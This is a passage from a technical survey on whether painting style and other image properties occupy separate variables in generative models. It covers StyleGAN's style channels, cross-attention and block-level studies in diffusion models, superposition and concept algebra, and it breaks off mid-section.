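No method can guarantee that a model trained on unlabelled pictures will give each property its own coordinates, but it may still come close. The most detailed evidence comes from StyleGAN, a GAN in which an experimenter can change thousands of internal numbers one at a time. Most of this evidence concerns photographs of faces.

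### From random numbers to style channels

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divided the generator into two networks. The mapping network takes a random list z of 512 numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, and turns it into another list w of the same length. The synthesis network makes the picture by starting from a small learned grid, which is the same for every picture, and enlarging it in stages. The list w affects the picture only by adjusting the feature maps at each stage.

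Each layer has its own linear formula for turning w into these adjustments. If x_i is a feature map with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the layer replaces it with

a_i (x_i − μ)/σ + b_i,

where a_i and b_i come from w. This is the adaptive instance normalisation used in style transfer. Karras and colleagues therefore call the adjustments "styles", although on a face they may control pose, glasses or hair colour. Because every layer normalises its maps first, an adjustment affects only one convolution before the next layer overrides it.

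StyleGAN2, a later version, scales each feature map by a single number. These numbers are called style channels, and the space of all their values is called StyleSpace. So a picture from StyleGAN2 has a code in each of three spaces: Z (the random lists), W (the lists w) and StyleSpace.

Karras and colleagues argue that W can be less entangled than Z because W does not have to follow a fixed distribution. Suppose a collection is half Impressionist harbours, a quarter Impressionist orchards and a quarter Cubist orchards. The coordinates of z are independent, so if some determined subject and others determined style, 50% × 25% = 12.5% of the generated pictures would be Cubist harbours. The discriminator would learn to reject these because the collection has none. Training therefore warps the relation between z and the picture until Cubist harbours disappear, which mixes subject with style. In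 W, the mapping network can avoid the region where Cubist harbours would be, so subject and style can keep separate coordinates.

This shows only that W can be disentangled. Karras and colleagues suppose that training favours disentanglement, because realistic pictures should be easier to produce from a disentangled code. To test this, they measured how well a flat boundary in each space separates faces with and without each of 40 attributes. Lower scores are better. StyleGAN scored 9.88 without a mapping network, 6.81 with a one-layer mapping network and 3.79 with eight layers. A traditional generator scored 10.78 in Z. With an eight-layer mapping network added, it scored 6.52 in W and 170.29 in Z. These results fit the argument, but they concern directions in W, not its individual coordinates.

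The empty region also limits editing. Copying Cubist coordinates into the code for a harbour would put that code there, and Karras and colleagues warn that the generator may produce poor pictures from parts of W that the mapping network never reaches.

### Scoring the three spaces

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) compared the spaces in *StyleSpace Analysis*, using Eastwood and Williams's scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They generated 500,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and recorded all three codes for each. Forty classifiers then scored the faces for attributes such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick. Wu and colleagues kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common among the generated faces. For each attribute, they took the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest, then used half of these 20,000 faces to train the probe and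 half to test it.

| Space | Numbers per picture | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleSpace | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W and StyleSpace are almost equally informative, as expected, because the StyleSpace code is a linear function of w and so cannot add information. They differ in how well single coordinates match single attributes.

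StyleSpace has almost 18 times as many coordinates as W, so a probe has more chances of finding one that fits. A second experiment suggests that this doesn't fully explain StyleSpace's advantage. It compared StyleSpace with W+, an extended space of about the same size (9,216 numbers) that gives each of the generator's 18 layers its own w. On a different set of images and 25 attributes, StyleSpace scored 0.63 for disentanglement and 0.81 for completeness, against 0.54 and 0.64 for W+. The advantage in disentanglement was smaller than in the first experiment.

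Using only the extremes makes the task easier. The scores exclude the middle 96% of faces, so a coordinate that separates the greyest hair from the least grey may not track the shades in between. The equivalent for painting would be testing a style code only on textbook examples of Impressionism.

The scores also depend on the classifiers and the choice of labels. Wu and colleagues report that the lipstick classifier can label a man with strong lipstick as having none, because its training data linked lipstick with women. A channel that controlled only lipstick would then match the labels imperfectly. Wu and colleagues also list one channel as a control for both black and blond hair, so it presumably makes hair darker or lighter. If the probe used this channel equally for those two labels and for no others, the channel's disentanglement score would be 1 − log 2/log 31, or about 0.80, even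 though the lightness of hair is arguably one property.

### Channels that act on one region

To find out what the channels control, Wu and colleagues first looked for channels that affect only one part of the picture. They computed how strongly each part of a generated image would respond to a small change in a channel, on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Another network divided the image into regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. For each region, they selected as many of the most responsive cells as the region has cells, and calculated

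overlap = (selected cells inside the region)/(cells in the region)².

Squaring a region's size favours small regions. If 150 of the hair's 200 cells were selected, its value would be 150/200², or about 0.004. If 10 of the mouth's 20 cells were selected, its value would be 10/20², or 0.025, and the channel would count as acting on the mouth. A channel qualified as locally active if the same region had the highest value in most of 1,000 images, and at least twice as often as any other region.

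In the face model, 1,871 (31%) of the 6,048 channels that scale feature maps were locally active, compared with 15% in the car model and 8% in the bedroom model. Over half of the face model's locally active channels acted on clothes or hair. Most locally active channels were in the middle layers.

A channel that acts on only one region may still control several properties, such as both the colour and the length of the hair. Wu and colleagues looked at edited pictures to judge what each channel controlled. Four channels for the ear, for example, gave separate control over its visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. Of the ten most localised channels for each region of the face, they found that between four and ten had a meaningful effect, though they acknowledge that such counts are subjective. They did not inspect all 1,871 channels this way, so that number is not a count of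 single-property controls.

### Finding the channel for an attribute

The second method starts from example pictures. To find the channels for grey hair, it takes the codes of several grey-haired faces and expresses each channel's value as a number of standard deviations above or below that channel's average over all generated faces. A channel's relevance is the absolute value of the mean of these numbers across the examples, divided by their standard deviation.

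Suppose three grey-haired faces have values of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 in one channel, and −1, 3 and 4 in another. Both channels have a mean of 2, but the standard deviations are 0.16 and 2.16. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives a relevance of about 12 for the first channel and 0.9 for the second. A channel ranks highly if its values are unusual in the same way in every example. The method needs no faces without the attribute, whereas InterfaceGAN needed about 10,000 faces with it and 10,000 without.

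Wu and colleagues tried this with 1,000 examples for each of 26 attributes and checked the 30 highest-ranked channels by eye. For 16 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute without visibly affecting others, and for 14 of those the top-ranked channel did. Gender, black hair and grey hair each had one controlling channel, while bangs had several, each producing a different kind of bangs.

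Far fewer examples are often enough. In a test with random sets of 10, 20 or 30 examples, a search counted as successful if the five highest-ranked channels included one that Wu and colleagues had already verified. With 20 examples and the search limited to channels that act on the relevant region, the success rate was above 92%. However, the test covered only sideburns, smiling and grey hair, which all have a fixed place on the face. Limiting the search by region would not help find a property that covers the whole picture.

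Wu and colleagues also measured the side effects of editing gender, grey hair and lipstick. They edited each face until the classifier score for the target attribute had changed by a set amount, then averaged the changes in the scores for the other attributes. Editing single channels changed the other attributes less than editing along the directions found by InterfaceGAN or by GANSpace, which uses principal components. This directly tests something close to restrictiveness, but it misses side effects that no classifier measures.

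Changing a single channel also takes the generator outside its normal operation. During generation, every StyleSpace code is computed from the 512 numbers in w, so the codes occupy at most 512 of the 9,088 dimensions. Fixing 9,087 channels will therefore usually determine the last one. Testing restrictiveness as Shu and colleagues define it would require drawing new values for that channel from the model, but usually only one value is possible. Single-channel edits therefore test how the synthesis network responds to codes it never received in training. Moderate edits of generated faces look natural. But when Wu and colleagues fitted a StyleSpace code directly to a photograph, later edits produced obvious flaws, even though the reconstruction was more accurate than with a code in W.

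### Properties that need several channels

Ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", had no clean single-channel control. Wu and colleagues found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, which are all associated with age, and concluded that changing age requires several channels together. Painting style is more like age than like an earring, because it also combines several properties that can vary separately.

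Kocasarı, Dirik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleMC*, found the same limit when they searched for edits that matched a written prompt. Changing a single channel could turn hair blond, but for the prompt "mohawk" this failed and made unrelated changes such as adding glasses. Changing a combination of channels produced the haircut. Such a combination is a direction in StyleSpace, so the result supports a subset claim only if other edits leave those few channels alone, which the experiment did not test.

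### The colour channels

StyleSpace also contains 3,040 channels that control how the network converts its feature maps into red, green and blue at each resolution. Wu and colleagues found none with a local effect. Randomly changing these channels altered the colours but not the shapes. Changes at coarse resolutions mainly affected the centre of the object, while changes at fine resolutions affected the whole image.

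These channels may matter most for a painting's palette, but the usual search for attributes excludes them. Wu and colleagues left them out, as did Kocasarı and colleagues, who explained that the channels "transform the entire image". That is a problem when the aim is to change someone's lipstick, but a painting style is supposed to affect the whole image.

As a group, the colour channels appear to satisfy restrictiveness for colour, since changing them does not change shapes. They do not satisfy consistency, because channels outside the group also change colours, including hair and lipstick colour. Wu and colleagues disturbed many colour channels at once, so their experiment does not show what any single channel does.

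Some of a picture's appearance does not depend on StyleSpace. StyleGAN adds random noise to its feature maps to place fine details such as individual hairs. When Karras and colleagues switched the noise off, the faces took on a featureless "painterly" look. Changing inputs outside the three codes can thus produce something similar to a change of painting style.

None of these experiments included painting style as an attribute. The face model had little chance to learn it because Karras and colleagues, who assembled its training photographs, had crowd workers remove any paintings.

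### A GAN trained on painterly objects

In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) trained StyleGAN2 on pictures in charcoal, ink pen and oil. They wanted to know whether a model trained without labels would separate an object's gloss, or shininess, from the picture's style, which here means its medium.

An existing set of 1.3 million painterly images was unsuitable because its different gloss levels came from different hand-painted spheres, so the brushstrokes changed along with the gloss. In a preliminary experiment, the model seemed to group pictures by their strokes. To prevent this, Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues took the least glossy painted sphere in each medium and divided it, pixel by pixel, by a computer rendering of the same sphere, which left a map of the brushstrokes with most of the shading removed. They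 applied this map to renderings of the sphere at seven gloss levels, then used style transfer software to carry each result over to other shapes.

The final set combines 3 media, 20 shapes, 4 kinds of lighting, 7 gloss levels and 6 colours, which gives 10,080 pictures. After training the generator on them, Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues trained an encoder to find a code for any picture in the set. Each code is in the W+ space and has 512 numbers for each of the generator's 16 layers, or 8,192 in total.

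They found that different layers carry different properties:

| Layers | Property |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Shape and lighting |
| 6 | Gloss |
| 8 | Style (medium) |
| 9–15 | Colour |

The main measure was conditional mutual information, how much a layer's code reveals about one property when the others are known. Even a useless code can appear informative by chance in a limited sample, so the researchers repeated the calculation with shuffled labels and subtracted the average of those results from the original. A two-dimensional map of layer 8's codes also showed three distinct clusters, one for each medium.

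A linear regression fitted to the layer 6 codes predicted gloss in pictures left out of the fitting, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between predicted and true levels. In a second regression, fitted to all 16 layers, scrambling layer 6 reduced accuracy more than scrambling any other single layer, so layer 6 holds information about gloss that the other layers cannot replace.

The evidence that the layers also control these properties is mostly visual. Moving the code in the early layers changed an object's shape and lighting, in the middle layers its gloss and style, and in the late layers its colour. Karras and colleagues had seen a similar order in faces when they copied some layers' adjustments from one picture to another. Coarse layers carried over pose and face shape, middle layers hairstyle and smaller features, and fine layers mainly colours and fine texture.

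A later experiment tested control of gloss more directly, but with a different generator, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues fed it the codes from the middle layers, generated five images at increasing gloss levels and asked people to put them in order. People placed 79% of the images in exactly the right position, compared with 66% for images from GPT Image 1.5, a general-purpose model that received the gloss level in words. There was no comparable test of whether changing layer 8 alters only the medium.

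### How far the result carries over to painting style

Finding style in layer 8 supports a claim about where style is located in the network. The layer is a subset of the model's variables only in a loose sense, because it contains 512 numbers. The study did not test individual coordinates, so the medium could depend on all 512 or on a few. Two directions would be enough to separate three clusters, but they need not line up with any coordinate.

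Style also fits into one layer partly because the data set labels colour separately. An orange oil painting and a blue one therefore have the same style, although many definitions of painting style include palette. If we count colour as part of style, the style variables span layers 8 to 15, which is half of the code. Lighting and composition, which some art historians would also include, belong to the early layers or do not vary.

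The data set also favours separation because every medium occurs with every shape, colour and gloss level, so the generator has no missing combinations to avoid. Karras and colleagues remark that artificial data sets of this kind hide the problem that led them to introduce W. A museum collection would be a harder test because many pairings of style and subject are missing. The styles are also very uniform, since all the pictures in one medium take their strokes from a single painted sphere, and a network could tell them apart by texture alone. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues found that the filters most informative about style worked much like edge detectors, which fits detecting the direction and spacing of strokes better than detecting something like a Cubist treatment of space.

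They trained four models on two to five styles to see whether the approach would extend to more styles. They measured compactness, which is the average distance of the codes from their centre, and path length, which is how abruptly pictures change along a line between two codes. Lower values are better for both.

| Number of styles | Compactness | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.13 | 54.32 |
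| 3 | 18.40 | 54.03 |
| 4 | 21.68 | 60.22 |
| 5 | 22.13 | 55.20 |

The path length hardly changed, but the codes spread out to twice their original distance from the centre. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues treat compactness as a proxy for disentanglement and conclude that the method can handle more styles. The proxy is weak, because how far the codes spread does not determine whether they mix properties. Neither measurement shows whether style was still in layer 8 when there were five styles. Five styles is also few compared with the 20 movements in Elgammal and colleagues' classifiers. The main model also cannot reproduce a medium it has not seen, such as watercolour, without further training.

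Wu and colleagues' relevance score could narrow the search within layer 8. The data set has 3,360 charcoal pictures, covering all combinations of shape, lighting, gloss and colour. A channel with the same unusual value in all these pictures would be a good candidate for a charcoal variable. Changing that channel in an oil painting would show whether it controls the medium or is only correlated with it.

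## Where in a text-to-image model does style act?

In a text-to-image model, style usually enters as words in the prompt, such as "in the style of Rembrandt". Researchers can look for where in the network these words change the picture. Most of this work therefore concerns whether style has a location, as it seemed to have in layer 8 of the StyleGAN trained on charcoal, ink and oil.

### How words influence positions in the picture

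A text encoder, often CLIP's, turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers. The denoising network keeps another list for each position in a grid that covers the unfinished picture. Cross-attention layers carry information from the words to the positions. One learned matrix turns the positions' lists into queries Q, and two others turn the words' lists into keys K and values V. The layer then computes

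M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),

where d is the length of a query. Each row of M contains one position's attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 across the words. The output for that position is the average of the words' values, using these weights.

With the two-word prompt "Cubist harbour", a position among the boats might have a score of 1 for "Cubist" and 2 for "harbour". The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.27 and 0.73. A position in the sky with the scores reversed also has the weights reversed. The boats therefore receive mostly the values for "harbour", and the sky mostly those for "Cubist".

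Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own matrices. Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, has 16 cross-attention layers with 8 heads each, or 128 in total. A technique called DAAM makes a heatmap for one word by enlarging that word's weights from every head, layer and denoising step to the size of the picture and adding them up. It then rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

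### The cow of Rembrandt

Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) used these heatmaps in *The Cow of Rembrandt* to ask whether content words and style words act on different parts of a picture. They paired each of 80 everyday subjects with each of 50 styles (23 artists and 27 movements) in four templates. This gave 16,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), such as "a painting of a giraffe in the Analytical Cubism style".

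In the main results, a pixel is kept for a word if the word's heatmap is 0.4 or higher there. The overlap between two words is the number of pixels kept for both, divided by the number kept for at least one. If "giraffe" covers 60 pixels, "Cubism" covers 50 and they share 10, the overlap is 10/100, or 0.10.

Some overlap is normal for any two words, so Ferrara and colleagues also computed a baseline. They paired the content word and the style word with each of the other words in the prompt, including "a" and "of", and averaged the overlaps. The separation score is the baseline minus the overlap between content and style. With a baseline of 0.40, the example would score 0.30.

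Content and style overlapped less than the baseline, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. The score hardly depended on the template but varied greatly with the words:

| | Highest average scores | Lowest average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | giraffe 0.43, banana 0.39 | bed 0.04, person 0.03 |
| Artist | Dürer 0.35, Sargent 0.33 | Kirchner 0.09, Rembrandt −0.07 |
| Movement | New Realism 0.39, Rococo 0.38 | Expressionism 0.09, Baroque 0.07 |

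Ferrara and colleagues observe that figurative movements tend to score higher than abstract ones. The extremes fit this pattern only loosely, since Baroque painting has the lowest score despite being figurative, while Minimalism scores 0.35.

Rembrandt was the only artist with a negative average. A prompt for a cow in his style produced a cow wearing clothes, and the heatmap for "Rembrandt" covered part of the clothing. A picture of a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mainly painted women, also included a woman. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a subject that often appears with a style in the training pictures can become part of what the style's name produces. If so, the name fails the restrictiveness condition, because using it changes what the picture shows.

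The positive score for "Rembrandt" and "person" together is harder to explain. Ferrara and colleagues attribute it to Rembrandt's many self-portraits, supposing that his name acts strongly on faces and human figures. But then his name should overlap more with "person", unless "person" acts mainly on other parts of the picture.

### Why separate heatmaps are weak evidence

A working style variable would affect the giraffe as well as the background. In the Cubist example, the heatmap for "Analytical Cubism" covers little of the giraffe. If the giraffe nevertheless looks Cubist, the style must have affected it in a way the heatmap doesn't show. If the giraffe doesn't look Cubist, the model has applied the style to only part of the picture. Neither outcome is evidence that style has its own variables.

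In the prompt "a Cubist painting of a giraffe", style can reach the giraffe by several routes. In CLIP's text encoder, the numbers for each word depend on the words before it, so the values for "giraffe" may already contain some Cubism. The marker at the end of the prompt can carry information about all the words. Other layers then pass information between parts of the image, so a style that enters through the background can spread to the animal.

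Overlap is equally hard to interpret. In the original code for the four harbour and orchard pictures, content and style are separate coordinates, but either can change the whole canvas, so their heatmaps would overlap completely. Conversely, a single variable could turn a giraffe into a zebra and make the background rougher, and these two effects would occupy separate regions.

The softmax also tends to separate the maps. Because a position's weights add up to 1, more weight for one word leaves less for the others. In the two-word example, the maps are exact opposites whatever the model has learned. The effect is weaker in longer prompts, and the baseline partly corrects for it because the same constraint applies to the other words. Ferrara and colleagues observed the attention weights without changing them, so their evidence is correlational.

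### Different prompts for different layers

In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) gave different prompts to different layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model's denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks its grid from 64 × 64 positions to 8 × 8 and then enlarges it again. When the coarse layers received "green lizard" and the fine layers received "red cube", the model produced a red lizard. Swapping the prompts produced a green cube.

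They then generated pictures from 64 pairs of prompts, such as "blue car, impressionism" and "red house, graffiti". At first, every layer received the first prompt. They switched the layers to the second prompt in stages, from the coarsest outwards, and used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched each object, colour and style. Switching the coarse layers was enough to change the object. The colour changed fully only when all the layers had switched. Style fell between the two, and every layer contributed to it.

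This intervention is direct evidence that the words for style act in more than one place. However, the layers always switched in the same order, so the experiment shows how the effects accumulate but not what each layer would do alone.

The results from attention weights are less consistent. Voynov and colleagues also compared the weights on 50 objects and 20 adjectives for style or texture, and found that coarse layers gave relatively more weight to objects and fine layers to appearance. Tang, Krinsky and Bharati (2025) compared 5 objects with 30 artists' names in Stable Diffusion 1.5 for *StyleProtect*, a method for making artworks harder to imitate. They found that the middle layers responded more strongly to style. Three of the four layers they selected work on the 16 × 16 grid, which Voynov and colleagues count as coarse.

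The two models have the same arrangement of cross-attention layers, so the choice of words may explain the difference. An artist's name can bring in typical subjects and compositions, as Kirchner's did, while an adjective for texture is less likely to. Both comparisons are correlational, but they suggest that where style appears to act depends on whether one defines it by artist or by appearance.

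### A block for content and a block for colour

Frenkel, Vinker and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA*, looked for a sharper division in SDXL. They tested six of its 11 blocks, each with ten attention layers, by giving one block a different prompt from the rest. For example, one block received "a photo of a tiger" while all the others received "a photo of a bunny". Across 400 pairs of prompts, they measured how closely each picture matched the prompt given to the single block. Blocks 2 and 4 had the most influence on the object, and block 5 on its colour.

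The prompts varied colour instead of style because CLIP was better at detecting changes in colour. This part of the study therefore shows where colour acts in the model, but gives little evidence about brushwork or Cubist space. CLIP's relative weakness at detecting style also casts some doubt on the style results of Voynov and colleagues, who measured style with CLIP.

The evidence about style comes from a second intervention using LoRA, a way to adapt a trained network with little compute. LoRA keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a correction ΔW = BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Frenkel and colleagues trained corrections for only blocks 4 and 5 to reproduce a single picture. They combined the block 4 correction from one picture with the block 5 correction from another, and the result had roughly the content of the first and the style of the second.

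In a test on 50 pairs of content and style pictures, this method, B-LoRA, produced results more similar to the style pictures than the alternatives did. Its results scored 0.88 on a similarity scale based on an image-recognition network, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 for the others. Their similarity to the content pictures was 0.79, below the best alternative's 0.84. In a survey, 34 people gave 1,020 answers about which of two results better transferred the style while keeping the content. They preferred B-LoRA to each of three alternatives in 88% to 94% of cases.

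The separation depends partly on the training. Frenkel and colleagues report that training the two corrections together separates style from content, but training each on its own does not. SDXL's blocks therefore seem to have tendencies that joint training can exploit, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model already has a block for style.

The division is also imperfect. An object's colour tends to go with the style, so the object can lose a colour essential to its identity. Background objects in the style picture can leak into the result. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) calls the split coarse-grained and notes that B-LoRA cannot recover how a stylised subject would look without the style. A content correction trained on a watercolour of a dog, for instance, may retain some of the watercolour. *UnZipLoRA* uses more blocks and divides them more finely between subject and style.

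Later methods separate content and style by design. *SplitFlux* (2025) uses a dedicated style block in FLUX, a newer generator. *CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) trains content and style corrections on separate sets of layers and uses markers in the prompt to direct each correction. Such methods can be useful for editing, but good results would not show that the generator already kept style in the chosen layers.

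### Attention heads

An attention head is a much smaller unit than a block. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) matched the 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 34 concepts, including animals, colour, material and image style. It represented each concept with ten words. The words for image style included "abstract", "cartoon", "sepia" and "pop art", but no artists' names.

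The matching of heads to concepts is correlational. While the model generated 2,100 pictures, the researchers compared each head's queries with the keys of one random word per concept. At each of the 50 denoising steps per picture, the concept with the largest average weight gained one point for that head, for a total of 105,000 points per head. A concept's points across all the heads, once rescaled, show how relevant each head is to that concept.

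To test the ranking, Park and colleagues intervened by multiplying the heads' attention weights by −2, one head after another. They started with the most relevant heads in one run and the least relevant in another, and measured how well the pictures still matched the words for the concept. If the ranking is right, the match should deteriorate sooner in the first run. The area between the two curves measures this difference:

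| Concept | Heads ranked by relevance | Random ranking, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric patterns | 14.75 | 0.27 |
| Furniture | 14.42 | 1.96 |
| Image style | 9.46 | −0.50 |
| Animals | 8.13 | 0.10 |
| Colour | 7.33 | 0.04 |
| Material | 6.63 | 1.86 |

The comparison used only three random rankings, and one of them scored 5.85 for material, almost as high as the real ranking. The result for style is clearer, since the best random ranking scored only 2.20. The prompts combined ten styles, such as cubist, impressionist and watercolour, with five landscapes.

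The intervention shows that some heads matter more for style than others. It doesn't show that these heads have no effect on content, because it weakened the influence of the landscape words as well as the style words, and the score measured only style.

An editing experiment comes closer to testing restrictiveness. To change a picture's style, Park and colleagues took the new style word's attention weights in each head and multiplied them by that head's relevance to image style. They asked people which edit better matched the new description while keeping the essential details of the original. For every 100 votes for this method, the next best received about 42. But the question combined both requirements, so the votes don't measure how well the method kept the content.

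Park and colleagues also calculated each head's relevance separately for each denoising step. The results grouped clearly by concept but not by step, so mostly the same heads appear to respond to style throughout the process. The ranking method also worked on SDXL, which has about 1,300 heads.

### Transformer models

Many generators newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net, so findings about coarse and fine layers may not apply to them. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) studied three such models: PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10). It tested 1,108 artists from WikiArt, as well as celebrities, landmarks, animals and other subjects.

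They first ranked the blocks by how much the artist's name contributed to the picture. An attention weight alone doesn't measure this, because a word with a large weight may have small values. For word j and position i, they therefore used

contribution = ‖Σ_h a_ij^h v_j^h W_o^h‖,

where a is the attention weight in head h, v is the word's value and W_o is the matrix that turns the head's result into the layer's output. They averaged the contribution over positions, prompts and random seeds.

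The researchers gave the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, for example roughly "a painting of a harbour" instead of "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh". The other blocks still received the artist's name. The researchers then used the style descriptor of Somepalli and colleagues to check whether the style was still recognisable.

In PixArt-α, changing the prompt in four of the 28 blocks removed the style of about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. The number may depend on how detailed a style is. Zarei and colleagues grouped the artists by the number of blocks and used GPT-4o, a language model, to compare the groups. It linked simple, abstract styles to fewer blocks and detailed, textured ones to more. They checked this against example pictures but not against art historians' descriptions.

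The ranking works nearly as well as an exhaustive search over groups of neighbouring blocks. In PixArt-α, the best group of six lowered the average style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767, while the six highest-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.778. Another combination of six non-neighbouring blocks might do better than either.

In a further test, PixArt-α was retrained to forget the styles of 30 artists. Retraining only five blocks removed the styles about as well as retraining the whole network, and did less damage to related concepts. This is some evidence that those blocks are selective for style, although they still contain a large share of the network.

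The pattern differed between the three transformers. In SANA, a few blocks had most of the influence on style, while in PixArt-α the influence was more spread out. An experimenter therefore could not assume that a model released in 2026 has a counterpart to SDXL's block 5, and would have to repeat the search.

### From a location to a set of variables

Layer-specific prompts come closest to testing the subset claim because each layer's input can be changed separately. Voynov and colleagues represent a word by 768 numbers for each of the 16 layers, or 12,288 in total. Suppose the style set S is the numbers for the fine layers, and T is those for the coarse layers. Changing S can turn a green lizard red, which violates restrictiveness unless the lizard's colour counts as style. Changing T violates consistency because every layer contributes to the style. Dividing the numbers by layer therefore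 does not seem to be enough, though another choice of S might do better.

The network's internal layers have even more variables. Each layer in SDXL's block 5 holds about 1.3 million numbers, with 1,280 at each position of a 32 × 32 grid. Even one attention head in such a layer produces dozens of numbers per position. To find out which of these numbers matter for style, researchers have to look inside the blocks, for instance with sparse autoencoders.

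The same location can also affect several properties. Frenkel and colleagues kept the block 4 correction for a picture, left out the block 5 correction and used prompts such as "made of gold" to change the object's appearance. Their division therefore treats material and colour as part of style, although a golden teapot and a clay one are different objects in any style. In SANA, the same few dominant blocks are important for artists, celebrities and landmarks.

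Park and colleagues' points form a table of heads and concepts, so one could use them to compute Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score for each head, which could show how specialised the head is. One would still have to intervene on a head with a high score for style to test whether changing it leaves the subject unchanged.

Zarei and colleagues' prompt replacement cannot show whether the selected transformer blocks control only style. The neutral prompt given to those blocks still named the subject, so a harbour would remain in the picture even if the blocks also controlled content such as its boats.

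## Is style a direction rather than a set of coordinates?

We can find the layers where style acts without knowing which of their numbers carry it, and perhaps no small set does. Most layers begin by computing weighted sums of the numbers they receive, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction that combines several of those numbers as easily as it can pick out a single number.

Suppose a layer computes Az from a code z. If we rotate the code to Rz and change the layer's weights to AR⁻¹, the output is still AR⁻¹Rz = Az. In the rotated code for the four harbour and orchard pictures, the unit that held the style coordinate would hold (v − u)/√2 instead. Both networks produce the same pictures, so we can't use the training data to choose between them.

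*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a code as having no privileged basis, and gives word embeddings and the main stream of data through a transformer as examples. CLIP's embeddings probably have no privileged basis either, because its training compares pictures with captions by the angle between their embeddings, and rotating all the embeddings together leaves every angle unchanged.

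The axes matter only if something in the network treats them differently from other directions. Often this is a nonlinearity applied to each number separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The Impressionist orchard has the original code (1, −1), which ReLU changes to (1, 0), erasing the style. Its rotated code is (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so undoing the rotation still gives (1, −1). The two codes are therefore no longer interchangeable, because they give different results after ReLU even when the rotation is undone.

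The independent noise in a VAE's encoder also favours alignment with the axes. In StyleGAN, each style channel scales its own feature map, whereas w affects the picture only through linear formulas that could compensate for any rotation of w. This may be one reason single coordinates matched attributes better in StyleSpace than in W.

### More features than dimensions

A privileged basis encourages features to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition, which works against this alignment. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

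Suppose we want to record whether a painting has gold leaf, Pointillist dots and woodcut lines in a two-dimensional code. We can give these three features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The code is the sum of the directions for the features present. To read a feature, we multiply the code by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and add the products.

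| Features present | Code | Readings (gold, dots, lines) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold leaf | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Gold leaf and dots | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 readings are interference. ReLU removes them when only one feature is present, so the result is exact. With two features present, each appears at half strength, and with three, all three cancel out.

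Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, about 1% of the pictures with any of them have more than one. If each appears independently in half the pictures, that share rises to 57%.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features in this way and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were nearly always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there were dimensions never improved a network's results.

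They warn that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. If the results do apply, rare styles should be more likely than common ones to share dimensions with unrelated features. A later study of similar toy models, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), found that networks tended to represent frequent features better than rare ones. A model might therefore represent Impressionism well and a minor school badly or not at all.

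Superposition also limits editing. If a painting has dots and we add gold leaf by moving its code along (1, 0), the reading for dots falls from 1 to 0.5. The direction for gold leaf is therefore not restrictive, because moving along it also weakens the dots. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition by giving each feature its own entry in a larger dictionary.

### Concept algebra

*Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) works out when a concept such as style should have its own subspace in a diffusion model. In its setup, a person writes a caption for a picture, and a latent variable C holds everything about the picture that matters to that person. A concept is any variable that C determines, such as the style or whether the picture shows a mathematician. A prompt corresponds to a probability distribution over concepts,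 so the prompt "a person" can leave the person's sex open.

They represent a prompt by its score,

s(y) = ∇_y log p(y | prompt),

where y is a noisy picture. The score is the direction in which a small change to y most increases its probability given the prompt. A diffusion model in effect computes it at every denoising step, so no further training is necessary.

Style and subject get separate subspaces if the picture is *causally separable*. This means that one part of the picture depends on the style, another on the subject and a third on neither, and that a reversible function combines the parts. The model must be able to produce the style part without knowing the subject, and vice versa. The probability of a picture is then a product of separate factors, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the score becomes

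s(y) = s_style(y) + s_subject(y) + s_0(y).

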